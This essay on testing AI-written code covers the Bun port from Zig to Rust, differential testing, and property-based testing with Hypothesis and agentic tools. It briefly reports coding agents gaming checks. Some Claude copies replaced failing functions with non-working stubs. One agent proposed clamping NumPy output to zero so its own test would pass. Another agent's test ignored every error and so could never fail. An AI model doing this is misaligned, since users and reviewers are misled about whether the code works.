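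The tests checked results better, but unevenly. They detected 84% of changes to returned values, but when Shi and colleagues replaced the contents of a returned object with default values, the tests detected the change in only 53 of 163 cases.

Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look, because a function that never receives null in practice may not need a test for it, and the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the test inputs. GPT-5.4 tried null more often when it planned its tests first (66% of the relevant places) than when asked directly (33%). Shi and colleagues assumed that every function was correct, so they could not measure how often the tests would have exposed a missing rule.

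Coverage does establish which code the tests have never run. Suppose an agent adds a separate line to the leap-year function that returns the wrong answer for the year 5000. Tests on 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 would all pass, but a coverage report would mark that line as never executed, and a reviewer would know to read it.

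## Porting Bun with its old test suite

A coverage report can't show that a program is missing a rule, but comparing the program with an older one that has the rule can. Developers who port a program, or translate it into another language, already have the older program. The agents that wrote Claude's C compiler had no older program's source code to translate. In May 2026, coding agents ported Bun, a widely used JavaScript toolkit, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The port is probably the best case yet for generating code against existing tests.

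### A million checks that came before the code

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and includes a package manager and a test runner. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), explains that Bun kept having memory bugs, such as using memory after freeing it. Bun was written in Zig, which leaves most memory cleanup to the programmer, whereas Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner, the only engineer on the port, translated 535,496 lines of Zig by running about 50 workflows in Claude Code, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. These figures are Sumner's own, and he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

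Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the original and the port. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.39 million checks. Some look for memory leaks, use up all the machine's network connections or start about 10,000 processes. Another runs a web framework and changes a file 100 times to check whether the running page keeps up with the changes. One test gives 25,000 nested tables to Bun's parser for TOML, a configuration format, and passes only if the parser reports an error.

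The agents could see all these tests and worked until every one passed, which usually makes a pass weak evidence. A pass is stronger evidence here because the agents were translating working code, so they were likely to get most of it right before any test ran. Suppose each attempt at translating a function has a 99% chance of being right, and half of the wrong attempts pass the tests. By the formula for repeated tries, about 0.5% of the accepted functions would be wrong, which is still about 100 in a program with 20,000 functions.

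### Stubs, reviewers and a merge

The first full translation didn't work. After Sumner had the agents split the code into about 100 packages, the compiler reported roughly 16,000 errors. Some copies of Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but don't do the job. Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand, telling the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

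Once the program could run tests, a workflow ran test files in batches of about 100 and saved the errors. One Claude instance proposed a fix for each failing test, two others looked for reasons the fix was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not its author's reasoning. One of them caught code that compiled but freed memory while a library was still using it.

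Two days after the first run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests really were running, tried some commands himself and merged the port into Bun's main codebase. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

He was then confident enough to commit to Rust, but "not yet confident enough to release it". After that, the team completed 11 rounds of automated security review and set up fuzzers for Bun's parsers. The fuzzers' first 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes, though some of the bugs may also have existed in the Zig version. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that the program uses memory correctly.

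### Nineteen regressions, and perhaps more

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in Zig and broke in Rust, and the team had fixed them all. He says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one in simplified form:

```
assert(add_file(path) == expected);          // Zig
debug_assert!(add_file(path) == expected);   // Rust
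```

In Zig, the program calls `add_file` whenever it reaches this line. Rust keeps the line in debug builds, which developers use while working, but removes it, along with the call to `add_file`, from release builds. Bun's development server therefore stopped recording a file it needed to update pages, and some pages broke in a way that testing a debug build could not have revealed.

Another regression came from a placeholder block size. Bun keeps a table of long filenames, and the port used blocks of 64 entries where the Zig code had used 2,048. This cut the table's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A test would have needed more than 270,000 filenames to expose the regression.

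Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August. The release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), two weeks later, label 15 of the bugs it fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out too early, and some downloads could lose their last part. It is unclear from the notes how many of the 15 came from the port. According to the release notes for *Bun 1.4* (2026), that version also added browser automation, image processing and much better compatibility with Node.js, the older program Bun is designed to replace.

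At least one of the 15 regressions probably had another cause. Joining the items of an array that contains itself produced an error in 1.4.0, but that operation is part of JavaScriptCore, the C++ engine inside Bun, which the port did not replace. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 list two more regressions, both introduced in 1.4.1.

The port therefore caused at least 19 regressions. We can't tell whether that is many or few without a human port of the same program for comparison. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in version 1.3.14 that version 1.4 fixes. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, apparently with little trouble.

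### The old program can answer new questions

Differential testing could have exposed any of the 19 regressions if someone had run the old and new Bun on the right input and compared the results. It makes a port easier to check than a new program because nobody has to work out the right answers in advance, so the tester can try as many inputs as computing time allows.

Suppose a calendar library in Python calculates `year // 4`, and an agent translates this into Rust as `year / 4`. Both give 505 for 2023. But Python's `//` rounds down and Rust's integer division rounds towards zero, so for the year −1 Python gives −1 and Rust gives 0. The old tests would miss this if they contain no negative years. A script that compares both versions on years from −10,000 to 10,000 would find the difference.

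The developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, relied on this kind of comparison when they ported part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. That part reads a script, builds a tree that represents its structure, and turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how Ladybird's founder, Andreas Kling, used hundreds of small prompts to direct Claude Code and Codex, producing 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks.

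Kling required the old and new versions to produce identical bytecode. They did so on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. He then browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script the browser encountered. By the end of the month, Ladybird (2026) had enabled the Rust version by default on all platforms.

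Comparing bytecode is much stricter than comparing test results. Matching output shows only that two versions of a script agree on that run, while the same engine will treat identical bytecode the same way on every later run, whatever data the script receives. The comparison still covers only the scripts Kling tried. It also suits a compiler better than most of Bun, where results can depend on the network or on which of two tasks finishes first. Sumner's post describes no similar side-by-side run on unfamiliar programs.

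### Old bugs and habits

If the old leap-year function returns "true" for 1900, a perfect port will too, and differential testing will find no difference. Bun's port copied a bug like this. The Zig code for the filename table could go one entry past the end, and real projects hit the bug in the Rust version because its blocks were smaller. Kling openly accepts the same risk. His first priority was compatibility with the C++ version, and correctness came "a close second". His Rust code even assigns registers the way the old code did, because otherwise the bytecode would differ.

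A port can fail an old test because it improves on the original program. One of Bun's tests expected an error when reading 25,000 nested TOML tables. The Rust version at first failed this test because it needed less memory for each level and could read them all. The whole suite later passed with no test deleted, so somebody must have changed either the test or the program.

Differences can also go unnoticed if nobody compares the behavior that changed. Prisma, a database company, describes running one script on both versions of Bun and finding a memory leak only in the old one. Comparing only the script's printed output might not have revealed the leak.

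A change that the specification permits can still break someone's program. According to Hyrum's law, once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, regardless of its documentation. Bun's bundler, which combines a program's files, creates certain objects that programs can modify, although under the JavaScript standard they should be read-only. In version 1.4.1 the developers added an option for the standard behaviour but left it off by default, presumably because turning it on might break existing programs.

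Python's `sum` function is another example. Since version 3.12 it has added decimal fractions more accurately:

```
sum([0.1] * 10)   # Python 3.9:  0.9999999999999999
                  # Python 3.12: 1.0
```

The new answer is better, but a company that compares its totals with ones it stored years ago will find discrepancies. To reproduce the old totals, it has to replace `sum` with a loop that adds the numbers one at a time. If it tests its program only with [1, 2, 3], it will see no difference and may conclude that the program needs no repair.

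### Accepted repairs that change the result

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how often such repairs get through a check before release. They built 73 tasks around documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In each task, a small program had to keep meeting the same requirement after an upgrade. In the main experiments, repairs were chosen from prepared pieces of code, so the researchers could run every repair and find all the wrong ones. They tested each repair on hidden inputs and compared its output with that of the old program on the old version, wherever the old output still mattered.

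The researchers then asked how many of the wrong repairs a simpler release check would accept. One version of the check used only typical inputs, and another added a single edge input that they wrote after reading the release note about the change. They later repeated the comparison on whole programs written by models, counting only wrong programs that ran without trouble on the typical input.

| Wrong repairs examined | Accepted with typical inputs | Accepted with one edge input added |
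|---|---|---|
| All possible repairs in 52 tasks | 41.0% | 6.5% |
| Programs by gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Programs by qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Programs by GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

One well-chosen input removed most of the false passes, except among programs by GPT-5.6-luna. That model was the strongest in the study and wrote few wrong programs, so its percentages are less certain. Still, a stronger model may well avoid the obvious mistakes, so the ones it does make are harder to detect.

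The same researchers wrote the edge inputs and the hidden inputs, which could have made the edge inputs seem more effective than they are. But GPT-5.6-luna, given only the release note and the visible requirement, wrote up to three inputs per task that did nearly as well, letting through 7.0% of the wrong repairs. The percentages also depend on which wrong repairs are included. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues added 233 wrong repairs that matched the old output on typical inputs, the edge input still let through an average of 16.8% of them.

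After an upgrade, someone also has to decide which old outputs are still correct. When the researchers kept only the inputs whose old outputs GPT-5.6-luna labelled as still correct, the share of wrong repairs accepted rose from 7.0% to 15.7%, because the model mislabelled some of the inputs that revealed the change and they were discarded.

A port has no release notes listing what changed, but a list of constructs that look alike in the two languages and behave differently could serve the same purpose. For Bun, the list would have included `assert` and `debug_assert!`, and a test of that difference would have had to run on a release build.

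## Property-based testing of Python libraries

The old version of Bun could supply correct answers for testing the new one, but most new code has no older program to compare it with. Testers can still often state a rule that every correct answer must obey. For example, sorting a list never changes its length. Property-based testing checks such a rule on many generated inputs, so testers don't have to write an expected result for each one.

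### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

The method became popular through QuickCheck, a Haskell tool of about 300 lines that Claessen and Hughes introduced in *QuickCheck* (2000). The tester writes a *property*, a small function that should return "true" for every input. A *generator* produces random inputs, and QuickCheck runs the property on 100 of them. If the property returns "false" for one, QuickCheck stops and prints that input as a counterexample.

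One of their examples is about reversing lists. Joining two lists and reversing the result is the same as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. If the tester forgets to swap the order when writing this property, QuickCheck might report a failure on the first test even though the reverse function is correct. With the lists [2] and [−2, 1], the function correctly returns [1, −2, 2], but the mistaken property expects [2, 1, −2].

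Random counterexamples can be large and hard to understand. Andy Gill, an early user, extended QuickCheck so that after a failure it searched for a smaller input of a similar form that also failed. Testers now call this *shrinking*. If a function mishandles repeated numbers and fails on a list of 40 numbers, shrinking might reduce the list to [0, 0], which makes the cause much easier to see.

Hypothesis is a tool of the same kind for Python. Hypothesis also tries 100 inputs per test unless the tester changes the number. It can shrink any input it generates, and the smaller inputs still obey the generator's rules, so a generator of sorted lists never leads to an unsorted counterexample. Here is a Hypothesis test for a sorting function:

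```
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(numbers):
    result = my_sort(numbers)
    assert len(result) == len(numbers)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
```

The `@given` line sets the generator, which here produces lists of whole numbers. The two assertions require the result to have the right length and to be in order, but they would also accept a function that returned the right number of zeros. To rule this out, the tester can require the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Together with the ordering requirement, this allows only one result for each list.

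### Common kinds of property

Most properties are weaker than that and leave room for some wrong programs:

| Kind of property | Example | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Compressing a file and decompressing it gives back the file | Both functions return the file unchanged |
| Invariant | Sorting a list doesn't change its length | The function returns the list unsorted |
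| Agreement with a simple model | A fast search finds the same item as a search that checks every item | Both searches contain the same mistake |
| Relation between two runs | sin(π − x) = sin(x) | The function returns 0 for every x |

Claessen and Hughes used QuickCheck to test a program that looks for contradictions in a set of logical statements. Their model was a second program that used a simpler method. Comparing the two revealed three bugs, all caused by unjustified assumptions about the input, such as the assumption that no statement would contain the same term twice.

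A *metamorphic relation* is a relation between two runs, and it is useful when nobody knows the right answer to either run. The tester doesn't need to know the sine of 1 to check that it equals the sine of π − 1. Similarly, nobody can say exactly which pages a search engine should return, but adding a filter should never produce more results.

### Leap years, 400 at a time

Any 400 consecutive years of the Gregorian calendar contain 97 leap years. There are 100 multiples of 4, and 3 of these are century years that don't count. The following test checks this for different starting years:

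```
@given(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=9600))
def test_count(start):
    years = range(start, start + 400)
    assert sum(is_leap(y) for y in years) == 97
```

The original leap-year function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, so it counts 100 leap years whatever the starting year. The first input tested therefore exposes the error.

Another true property is that two years 400 years apart are either both leap years or both not. The faulty function also satisfies this property, because 400 is divisible by 4, so testing it would not expose the fault on any input. This second property follows from the first. Moving a 400-year window forward by one year drops the first year and adds the year 400 years later, so the count can stay at 97 only if both of those years are leap years or neither is.

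The choice of property matters far more here than the number of inputs, but choosing well takes some knowledge of the calendar. An author who has the rule wrong might require years 4 apart to give the same result, and a correct function would then fail the test. Even requiring 97 leap years in every 400 isn't a complete specification, because a function that treated 1900 as a leap year and 2000 as an ordinary one, repeating every 400 years, would still pass.

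### What a clean run shows

Suppose a test passes on *n* inputs that the generator chose independently. Let *p* be the chance that an input from this generator makes the property fail. The chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, we can solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small. If the failure rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of *n* passes in a row would be below 5%, so statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound. The bound is about 3% after 100 passes and 0.03% after 10,000. It takes three million passes to show, at the same confidence, that fewer than one input in a million fails.

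Suppose the test for the leap-year function has a perfect oracle, such as a correct function to compare with. The faulty function is wrong for 3 years in 400, or 0.75%, so the chance that 100 random years all miss the error is 0.9925¹⁰⁰, or about 47%. It takes 398 random years to bring this chance below 5%. Testing 400 consecutive years takes only two more tests and is certain to find the error.

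The bound applies only to inputs drawn the way the generator draws them. The faulty function never fails on years from 1901 to 2099, but a program that processes records from 1900 could fail on all of them. Claessen and Hughes note that some commercial tools try to match the data a system will meet in real use, which lets testers estimate how often the system will fail. They point out that nobody knows what data later users will give a reusable function. The bound also covers only failures of the tested property, and the faulty function never violates the rule that years 400 apart agree.

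Hypothesis doesn't choose inputs independently, so the bound is at most a rough guide for its tests. *Domain and distribution*, a page of the tool's documentation, states that the developers aim for the distribution most likely to find bugs quickly, rather than a uniform or realistic one. Hypothesis favors the ends of a range, reuses earlier inputs with parts copied or altered, and tries constants it finds in the program's source code. It also avoids repeats. If a test has only 20 possible inputs, Hypothesis stops after trying all 20, and a run with no failures is then a complete check.

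None of these methods is much help with the leap-year error. Hypothesis's source code lists special whole numbers to try, including large powers of 2 and 10, factorials, and the numbers on either side of them. The faulty function gives the right answer for every number on the list. The powers of 10, for example, start at 100,000 and are all divisible by 400. Constants taken from the program would help more if they included 100 or 400, but the only constant in the faulty function is 4.

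### Inputs that chance rarely produces

Some properties apply only to inputs that meet a certain condition. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, so QuickCheck had to discard every random list that wasn't already sorted. An empty list always counts as sorted, but a list of 10 different numbers in random order has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of being sorted, so QuickCheck kept mostly short lists. In one run of 100 tests, 81 used a list with at most one number, and a badly wrong insertion function could pass all 81.

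They had a worse experience with a program for matching logical expressions. It passed every test, but in over 95% of the relevant cases one of the two expressions was a single variable, which matches almost anything. They then wrote a generator that made each pair by replacing different parts of one expression with variables, which cut the share of trivial cases to 20–25%. They warn that passing many tests on trivial inputs can create "a false sense of security".

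For this reason, Claessen and Hughes let testers control how often each kind of input appears. Hypothesis's developers deliberately don't, because they think people are bad at choosing distributions that find bugs. People concentrate on the errors they already suspect and neglect those that haven't occurred to them. The leap-year function gives some support to both views. This generator picks ordinary years and century years:

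```
st.one_of(st.integers(1, 9999),
          st.integers(1, 99).map(lambda n: n * 100))
```

If the generator picks century years and other years equally often, about 38% of its years expose the error, and the chance that ten independent inputs all miss it is below 1%. But anyone who thinks of writing this generator already suspects that century years need special handling.

*Coverage guidance* needs less insight from the tester. Like the fuzzer that found bugs in SQLite, the tool makes new inputs by changing ones that reached new code. *Coverage Guided, Property Based Testing* (Lampropoulos, Hicks and Pierce, 2019) gives the example of the unsorted list [1, 3, 2, 4]. If a random change turns it into [1, 3, 5, 4], the code that checks the order gets one step further before it finds a number out of order. The tool therefore keeps the new list, and another change may produce a sorted one.

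They tried this on two simulated computers that should keep secret data from leaking out. The property was a relation between two runs. If two starting states differ only in their secrets, an outside observer should see no difference between the runs. Two random states almost never agree on everything public, so ordinary random testing rarely gets as far as checking the property. Lampropoulos and colleagues removed individual security checks from the computers and measured how long each tool took to notice:

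| Method | Simpler computer | More realistic computer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random inputs | Mostly nothing after an hour | Most bugs not found in eight hours |
| Coverage guidance | Most bugs within seconds | Most bugs within a few minutes |

Ordinary property-based testing found most of the bugs in under a second when it used generators that experts had written by hand. But those generators had taken most of a person-year to develop and were almost 1,000 lines long.

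HypoFuzz adds coverage guidance to existing Hypothesis tests. This would make little difference for the leap-year function, whose single line has no branches. The year 1900 takes the same path as 2023, so coverage gives no reason to try one year over another. The tester can then only think of a better property or run more inputs. Hypothesis's developers consider tens of thousands of inputs reasonable for a one-off test, and they have seen new bugs in SymPy appear only after several million.

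### An agent that looks for properties

Few programmers write property-based tests, partly because it is hard to think of good properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent write the tests, using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 and a long prompt. Their co-authors were Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who also works on Hypothesis, and Nicholas Carlini, who later ran the C compiler project.

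The agent reads a Python module's documentation and source code, and looks at how other code calls its functions. It then proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests for them and runs the tests. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the library or the test is wrong by checking whether the failure is repeatable, the input is realistic and the library is meant to have the property. The prompt limits it to properties with strong evidence in the documentation, the comments or the way other code uses the function. Code that a model has just written often isn't used by other code yet, so that last kind of evidence is missing.

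The agent also questions tests that pass. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account by Maaz and colleagues on Anthropic's website, describes a run in which the agent noticed that its test ignored every error and so could not fail. When the agent removed the code that ignored errors, the test failed and revealed a bug.

To avoid false alarms, the prompt instructs the agent to prefer a generator that misses some valid inputs over one that produces invalid ones, and to treat failures on extreme inputs that break a function's unstated assumptions as weak evidence of a bug. This is sensible for an agent that sends reports to busy maintainers, but it leaves the handling of invalid inputs largely unchecked. For example, the agent could test a leap-year function thoroughly on whole numbers and never try 2023.5.

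Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 100 Python packages. They picked 15 from Python's standard library and 15 other well-known ones, and drew the remaining 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent examined 933 modules and wrote 984 bug reports, and the model usage cost $5,474. It reported nothing in 147 modules, but the researchers didn't measure how many bugs it missed, so those modules may contain bugs too.

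Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 28 (56%) valid. They would have sent 16 (32%) to the maintainers, since some valid bugs were too minor to report. With a sample this small, the share of all reports that are valid could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

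The 50 reports came from the top 80% as scored by Claude, so the share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower than the 56% found in the sample. If every report in the bottom fifth were invalid, the share would be about 45%. Maaz and colleagues put the cost of a valid bug at $9.93 and call this an upper bound, but at 45% the cost would be about $12.40. Neither figure includes the cost of human review, which took experts an average of an hour per bug in a later phase of the project. The later account describes the 50 reports as "manually selected", whereas the paper describes them as randomly drawn. The paper is more detailed and probably right. If the reports were in fact manually selected, the 56% would be weak evidence about the rest.

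To rank the reports, Claude scored all of them again using stricter criteria, and 21 received full marks. Of these, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. A maintainer who read only those 21 would have seen few false alarms but would probably have missed several hundred valid reports.

### Two bugs and their repairs

One of the bugs was in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. Its function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent tested whether the function ever returned a negative number, using means of 100 million or more, and soon found that it did.

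The function subtracted two large, nearly equal numbers. A computer usually stores about 16 significant digits of a number, so a subtraction like this can leave few correct digits in the answer. In Python, `(1e16 + 1) - 1e16` gives 0 instead of 1. When the true answer is very small, the rounding error can be larger than the answer and make the computed result negative.

The agent suggested replacing negative results with 0. Its own test accepted 0, so it would then have passed. But 0 isn't a possible value either, and the other small results would still have been inaccurate. Maaz and colleagues instead rewrote the calculation to avoid the subtraction problem. NumPy's maintainers found that this reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude and accepted the change.

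The second bug was in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service. The function `slice_dictionary` should split a dictionary, Python's table of names and values, into chunks of a given size. In simplified form, its code was:

```
for _ in range(0, len(data), size):
    yield dict(itertools.islice(data.items(), size))
```

`islice` takes the first few entries, but it starts from the beginning of the dictionary each time, so every chunk is a copy of the first. The agent tested the round-trip property that recombining the chunks gives the original dictionary. Hypothesis reported a counterexample with two entries and a chunk size of 1, where the function returned the first entry twice and lost the second. The function works when the dictionary fits into one chunk, so a hand-written test with a small dictionary could easily have missed the bug. The maintainers accepted a fix that starts each chunk where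 the previous one ended.

In this first phase, Maaz and colleagues reported five bugs to maintainers, who accepted repairs for three. The third repair added a missing bracket to a color code in a text-processing library.

### Properties that the libraries never promised

A fourth report was about `item_hash`, a function in another Amazon tool. The function computes a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The bug was real, because a coding mistake gave every list the same fingerprint. But the agent's property was that any two different lists should have different fingerprints, and the function sorts a list's items before computing the fingerprint, apparently so that order doesn't matter. After the agent's repair, [1, 2] and [2, 1] would still have the same fingerprint, so the agent's test would reject the repaired function if it tried that pair.

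The fifth report was invalid. The dateutil library calculates the date of Easter by three methods, and the agent expected every result to be a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, the Julian method gave 19 April, which is a Friday in Python's calendar, and the Orthodox method gave 5 May.

Both results are correct and refer to the same day. The Julian method returns a date in the Julian calendar, which treats every fourth year as a leap year and will be 16 days behind the Gregorian calendar by 2480. Python's date type assumes the Gregorian calendar, so it gives the wrong weekday. The maintainers said the behavior was intended, though they agreed it was confusing. The agent had suggested raising an error whenever the date wasn't a Sunday in March or April, which would have broken the function for people who wanted Julian dates. The test in the agent's report couldn't have found a problem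 because it ignored every error, including its own failed checks.

The agent also reported a bug in `LookupDict`, a class in the web library requests. The class is built on Python's dictionary type and has "dict" in its name, so the agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary and found that it didn't. Somebody had raised the same issue in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that the class wasn't meant to behave like one. The agent's inference was reasonable, since a person had made it too, but the library's developers had never promised that behavior.

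Maaz and colleagues don't say how many of the invalid reports had this cause. In Claessen and Hughes's experience, the errors QuickCheck found were split about evenly between generators, properties and programs. They thought the errors in properties were worth finding because each one revealed a misunderstanding of what the program does. That is useful to programmers testing their own code, but a maintainer who receives such a report from someone else's agent has to explain what the library was meant to do, and may gain only a reason to improve its documentation.

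## Property-based tests for code a model has just written

Maaz and colleagues' agent could take its properties from the documentation and callers of established libraries. When a model has just written the code, the only description is often the user's request, so a model that writes properties for it has to take them from that request or from the code itself, which the same model may have written.

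### Passing programs that break a property

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Holloway, Wang and colleagues measured how often model-written properties catch mistakes that unit tests miss. Their method, X-PBT, runs model-written property-based tests on generated programs that have passed a benchmark's unit tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, all since superseded, wrote the programs for tasks from HumanEval and MBPP+, an enlarged version of MBPP.

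Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a property. On MBPP+, between 3.6% and 7.4% of the programs that also passed the held-out tests failed a property.

A failure can mean that either the program or the property is wrong. To tell which, Holloway and colleagues audited failures by hand and found that 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. MBPP+ takes its expected answers from a reference solution, so a program that makes the same mistake as the reference passes every test, however many there are. A property doesn't depend on the reference, so it can catch the mistake in both.

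The other 74% could include properties that the task never required. This matters because most programs that have passed a test suite are correct, so even a small rate of false alarms can produce as many failures as the real bugs do. Suppose property tests catch 80% of wrong programs and wrongly reject 4% of correct ones:

| Code under test | Share that is wrong | Share that fails a property | Share of failures that are real |
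|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 20% | 19.2% | 83% |
| Drafts that passed unit tests | 5% | 7.8% | 51% |
| Functions in a mature library | 1% | 4.8% | 17% |

These rates are invented, but the 7.8% in the middle row is well within the range that Holloway and colleagues found. Their percentages therefore can't be read as the share of wrong programs. Some of the failures may be false alarms, and the properties probably missed other mistakes.

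### A provider named `__proto__`

Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, writes a specification before it writes code, then turns some of the requirements into properties. Dakwala's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes how Kiro built part of a chat application that stores API keys, the secret codes that let a program use services such as OpenAI's. The application saves each key in the browser under the provider's name. Kiro tested the round-trip property that saving a key under any provider name and then loading it returns the same key.

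The test had a limit of 100 inputs, and it failed on the 75th. Shrinking reduced the counterexample to a provider called `__proto__` and a key consisting of spaces. The following JavaScript shows the problem:

```
const keys = {};
keys["openai"] = "abc";
keys["__proto__"] = "xyz";

keys["openai"];      // "abc"
keys["__proto__"];   // an object, not "xyz"
```

Most JavaScript objects have a *prototype*, another object from which they inherit data and functions, and `__proto__` is the built-in name for it. The assignment in the third line would therefore replace the prototype instead of storing a key, but a prototype can't be a piece of text, so JavaScript ignores the assignment without an error. The last line then returns the original prototype, which looks like an empty object.

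Someone writing examples by hand would probably try "openai" and "anthropic", and both would work. A programmer who thought to try `__proto__` would probably have avoided the mistake in the code.

Ordinary random text would almost certainly have missed it too, since only one of the about 6 × 10¹⁷ strings of nine printable characters is `__proto__`. The test found it because Kiro used fast-check, a JavaScript library whose developers had added the string to their generator as a known source of bugs. Such lists help catch mistakes that many programs share, but are less useful for mistakes about one program's rules. Hypothesis's list of special numbers, for instance, doesn't include 1900.

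Luck also played a part. If each input had a 1 in 75 chance of being `__proto__`, about a quarter of runs with 100 inputs would never include it.

Despite the title of his post, Dakwala says that nobody could have exploited the bug, because the program discards the object right after saving its contents, but he argues that later changes to the code could have made the bug dangerous. Kiro fixed the code by making the lookup safer and by using an object without a prototype, in which `__proto__` is an ordinary name.

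A developer could also have decided that the application should reject this name, since no real provider uses it. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* says that when the tool finds a conflict it can't easily settle, it lets the developer choose whether to fix the code, the specification or the test. Both accounts come from the product's maker and describe successes, and neither reports how often Kiro's properties miss bugs or raise false alarms.

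### Ten programs in five domains

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried model-written properties on much larger systems. These were established programs, so the study can't show how often newly generated code is wrong, but it does show what kinds of mistakes such properties find. The researchers used Maaz and colleagues' agent, mostly with Claude Opus 5, and reported 180 bugs:

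| Domain | Programs | Bugs reported | New bugs that maintainers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | JAX, PyTorch | 50 | 30 |
| Running language models | vLLM, SGLang | 66 | 8 |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, ArangoDB | 32 | 5 |
| System software | OpenSSH, cronie | 18 | 14 |
| Compilers | GCC, Clang | 14 | 8 |

Maintainers also confirmed 44 bugs that others had already reported, and they rejected 3 reports. They had not yet answered the remaining 68.

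Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or unhandled errors. The other 156 were wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss. For example, ArangoDB has a function that replaces one piece of text with another. The agent compared it with Python's replace function and found that when the original text was empty, it returned null with a warning instead of an empty text. The developers merged a fix the next day.

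Naziri and colleagues sampled 30 failures from the agent's tests and found that 9 (30%) were real bugs, which is the closest they come to a single figure for the share of valid properties. For Proptest-AI, an older tool that gives the model only a function's documentation and never runs the tests, 4 of 30 (13%) were real. The samples are too small to show that the agent was better. Low shares are expected in mature software, where few functions are wrong. Maintainers rejected so few reports because a model had first filtered the failures, and the researchers had then read and reproduced each bug before reporting it.

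The agent rarely tested whether a program rejects invalid input, which was the main check in only about 6% of a sample of 500 tests. Some tests discarded every input that the program refused. One test of Clang skipped any generated program that didn't compile, so it could never detect Clang wrongly rejecting valid code.

The finished tests can also omit failures that an agent found. While testing a PyTorch function, the agent reported a failure on calls with no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generated such calls, so running that test alone would not have revealed the failure.

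### Using failed properties to repair code

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, use properties to help a model correct its own programs. Their system, the Property-Generated Solver, gives one model the job of writing the program and another, or a second copy of the same one, the job of testing it:

1. The tester reads the task and writes five properties, with code to check them.
2. It discards any property that contradicts the examples supplied with the task.
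3. It generates 64 inputs and runs the program on them.
4. It picks the shortest input that breaks a property, and sends the programmer that input, the program's output and the broken property.
5. The programmer revises the program, and the process repeats up to five times.

In one task, players pass a ball *k* times, and each player always passes to the same person. Every player has a number, and the program must find the largest possible total of the numbers of the starting player and everyone who then receives the ball. The first program used a shortcut for passes that go round in a circle. The tester required it to agree with a step-by-step simulation whenever there were at most 100 passes. With three players and four passes, the simulation gave a total of 4 for one starting player, but the shortcut gave 5. The model then replaced the shortcut with a different method.

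On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, the system raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 63.1% to 75.5%. The best competing method reached 72.8% with the same limit of five revisions, so most of the improvement came from having feedback and more attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the system scored 70.2%, compared with 65.5% for an existing coding agent using the same model.

He and colleagues also tested the system with a version of DeepSeek-R1 on LiveCodeBench, adding its parts one at a time. Choosing the shortest failing input added 2.8 points, and describing failures as broken properties added only 1.3. Discarding properties that contradicted the examples added another 3.1, and repeated revision added 4.9. Model-written properties were therefore much more useful when the tester could check them against answers known to be right. Unlike contest problems, ordinary requests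 to a coding agent often come without such answers.

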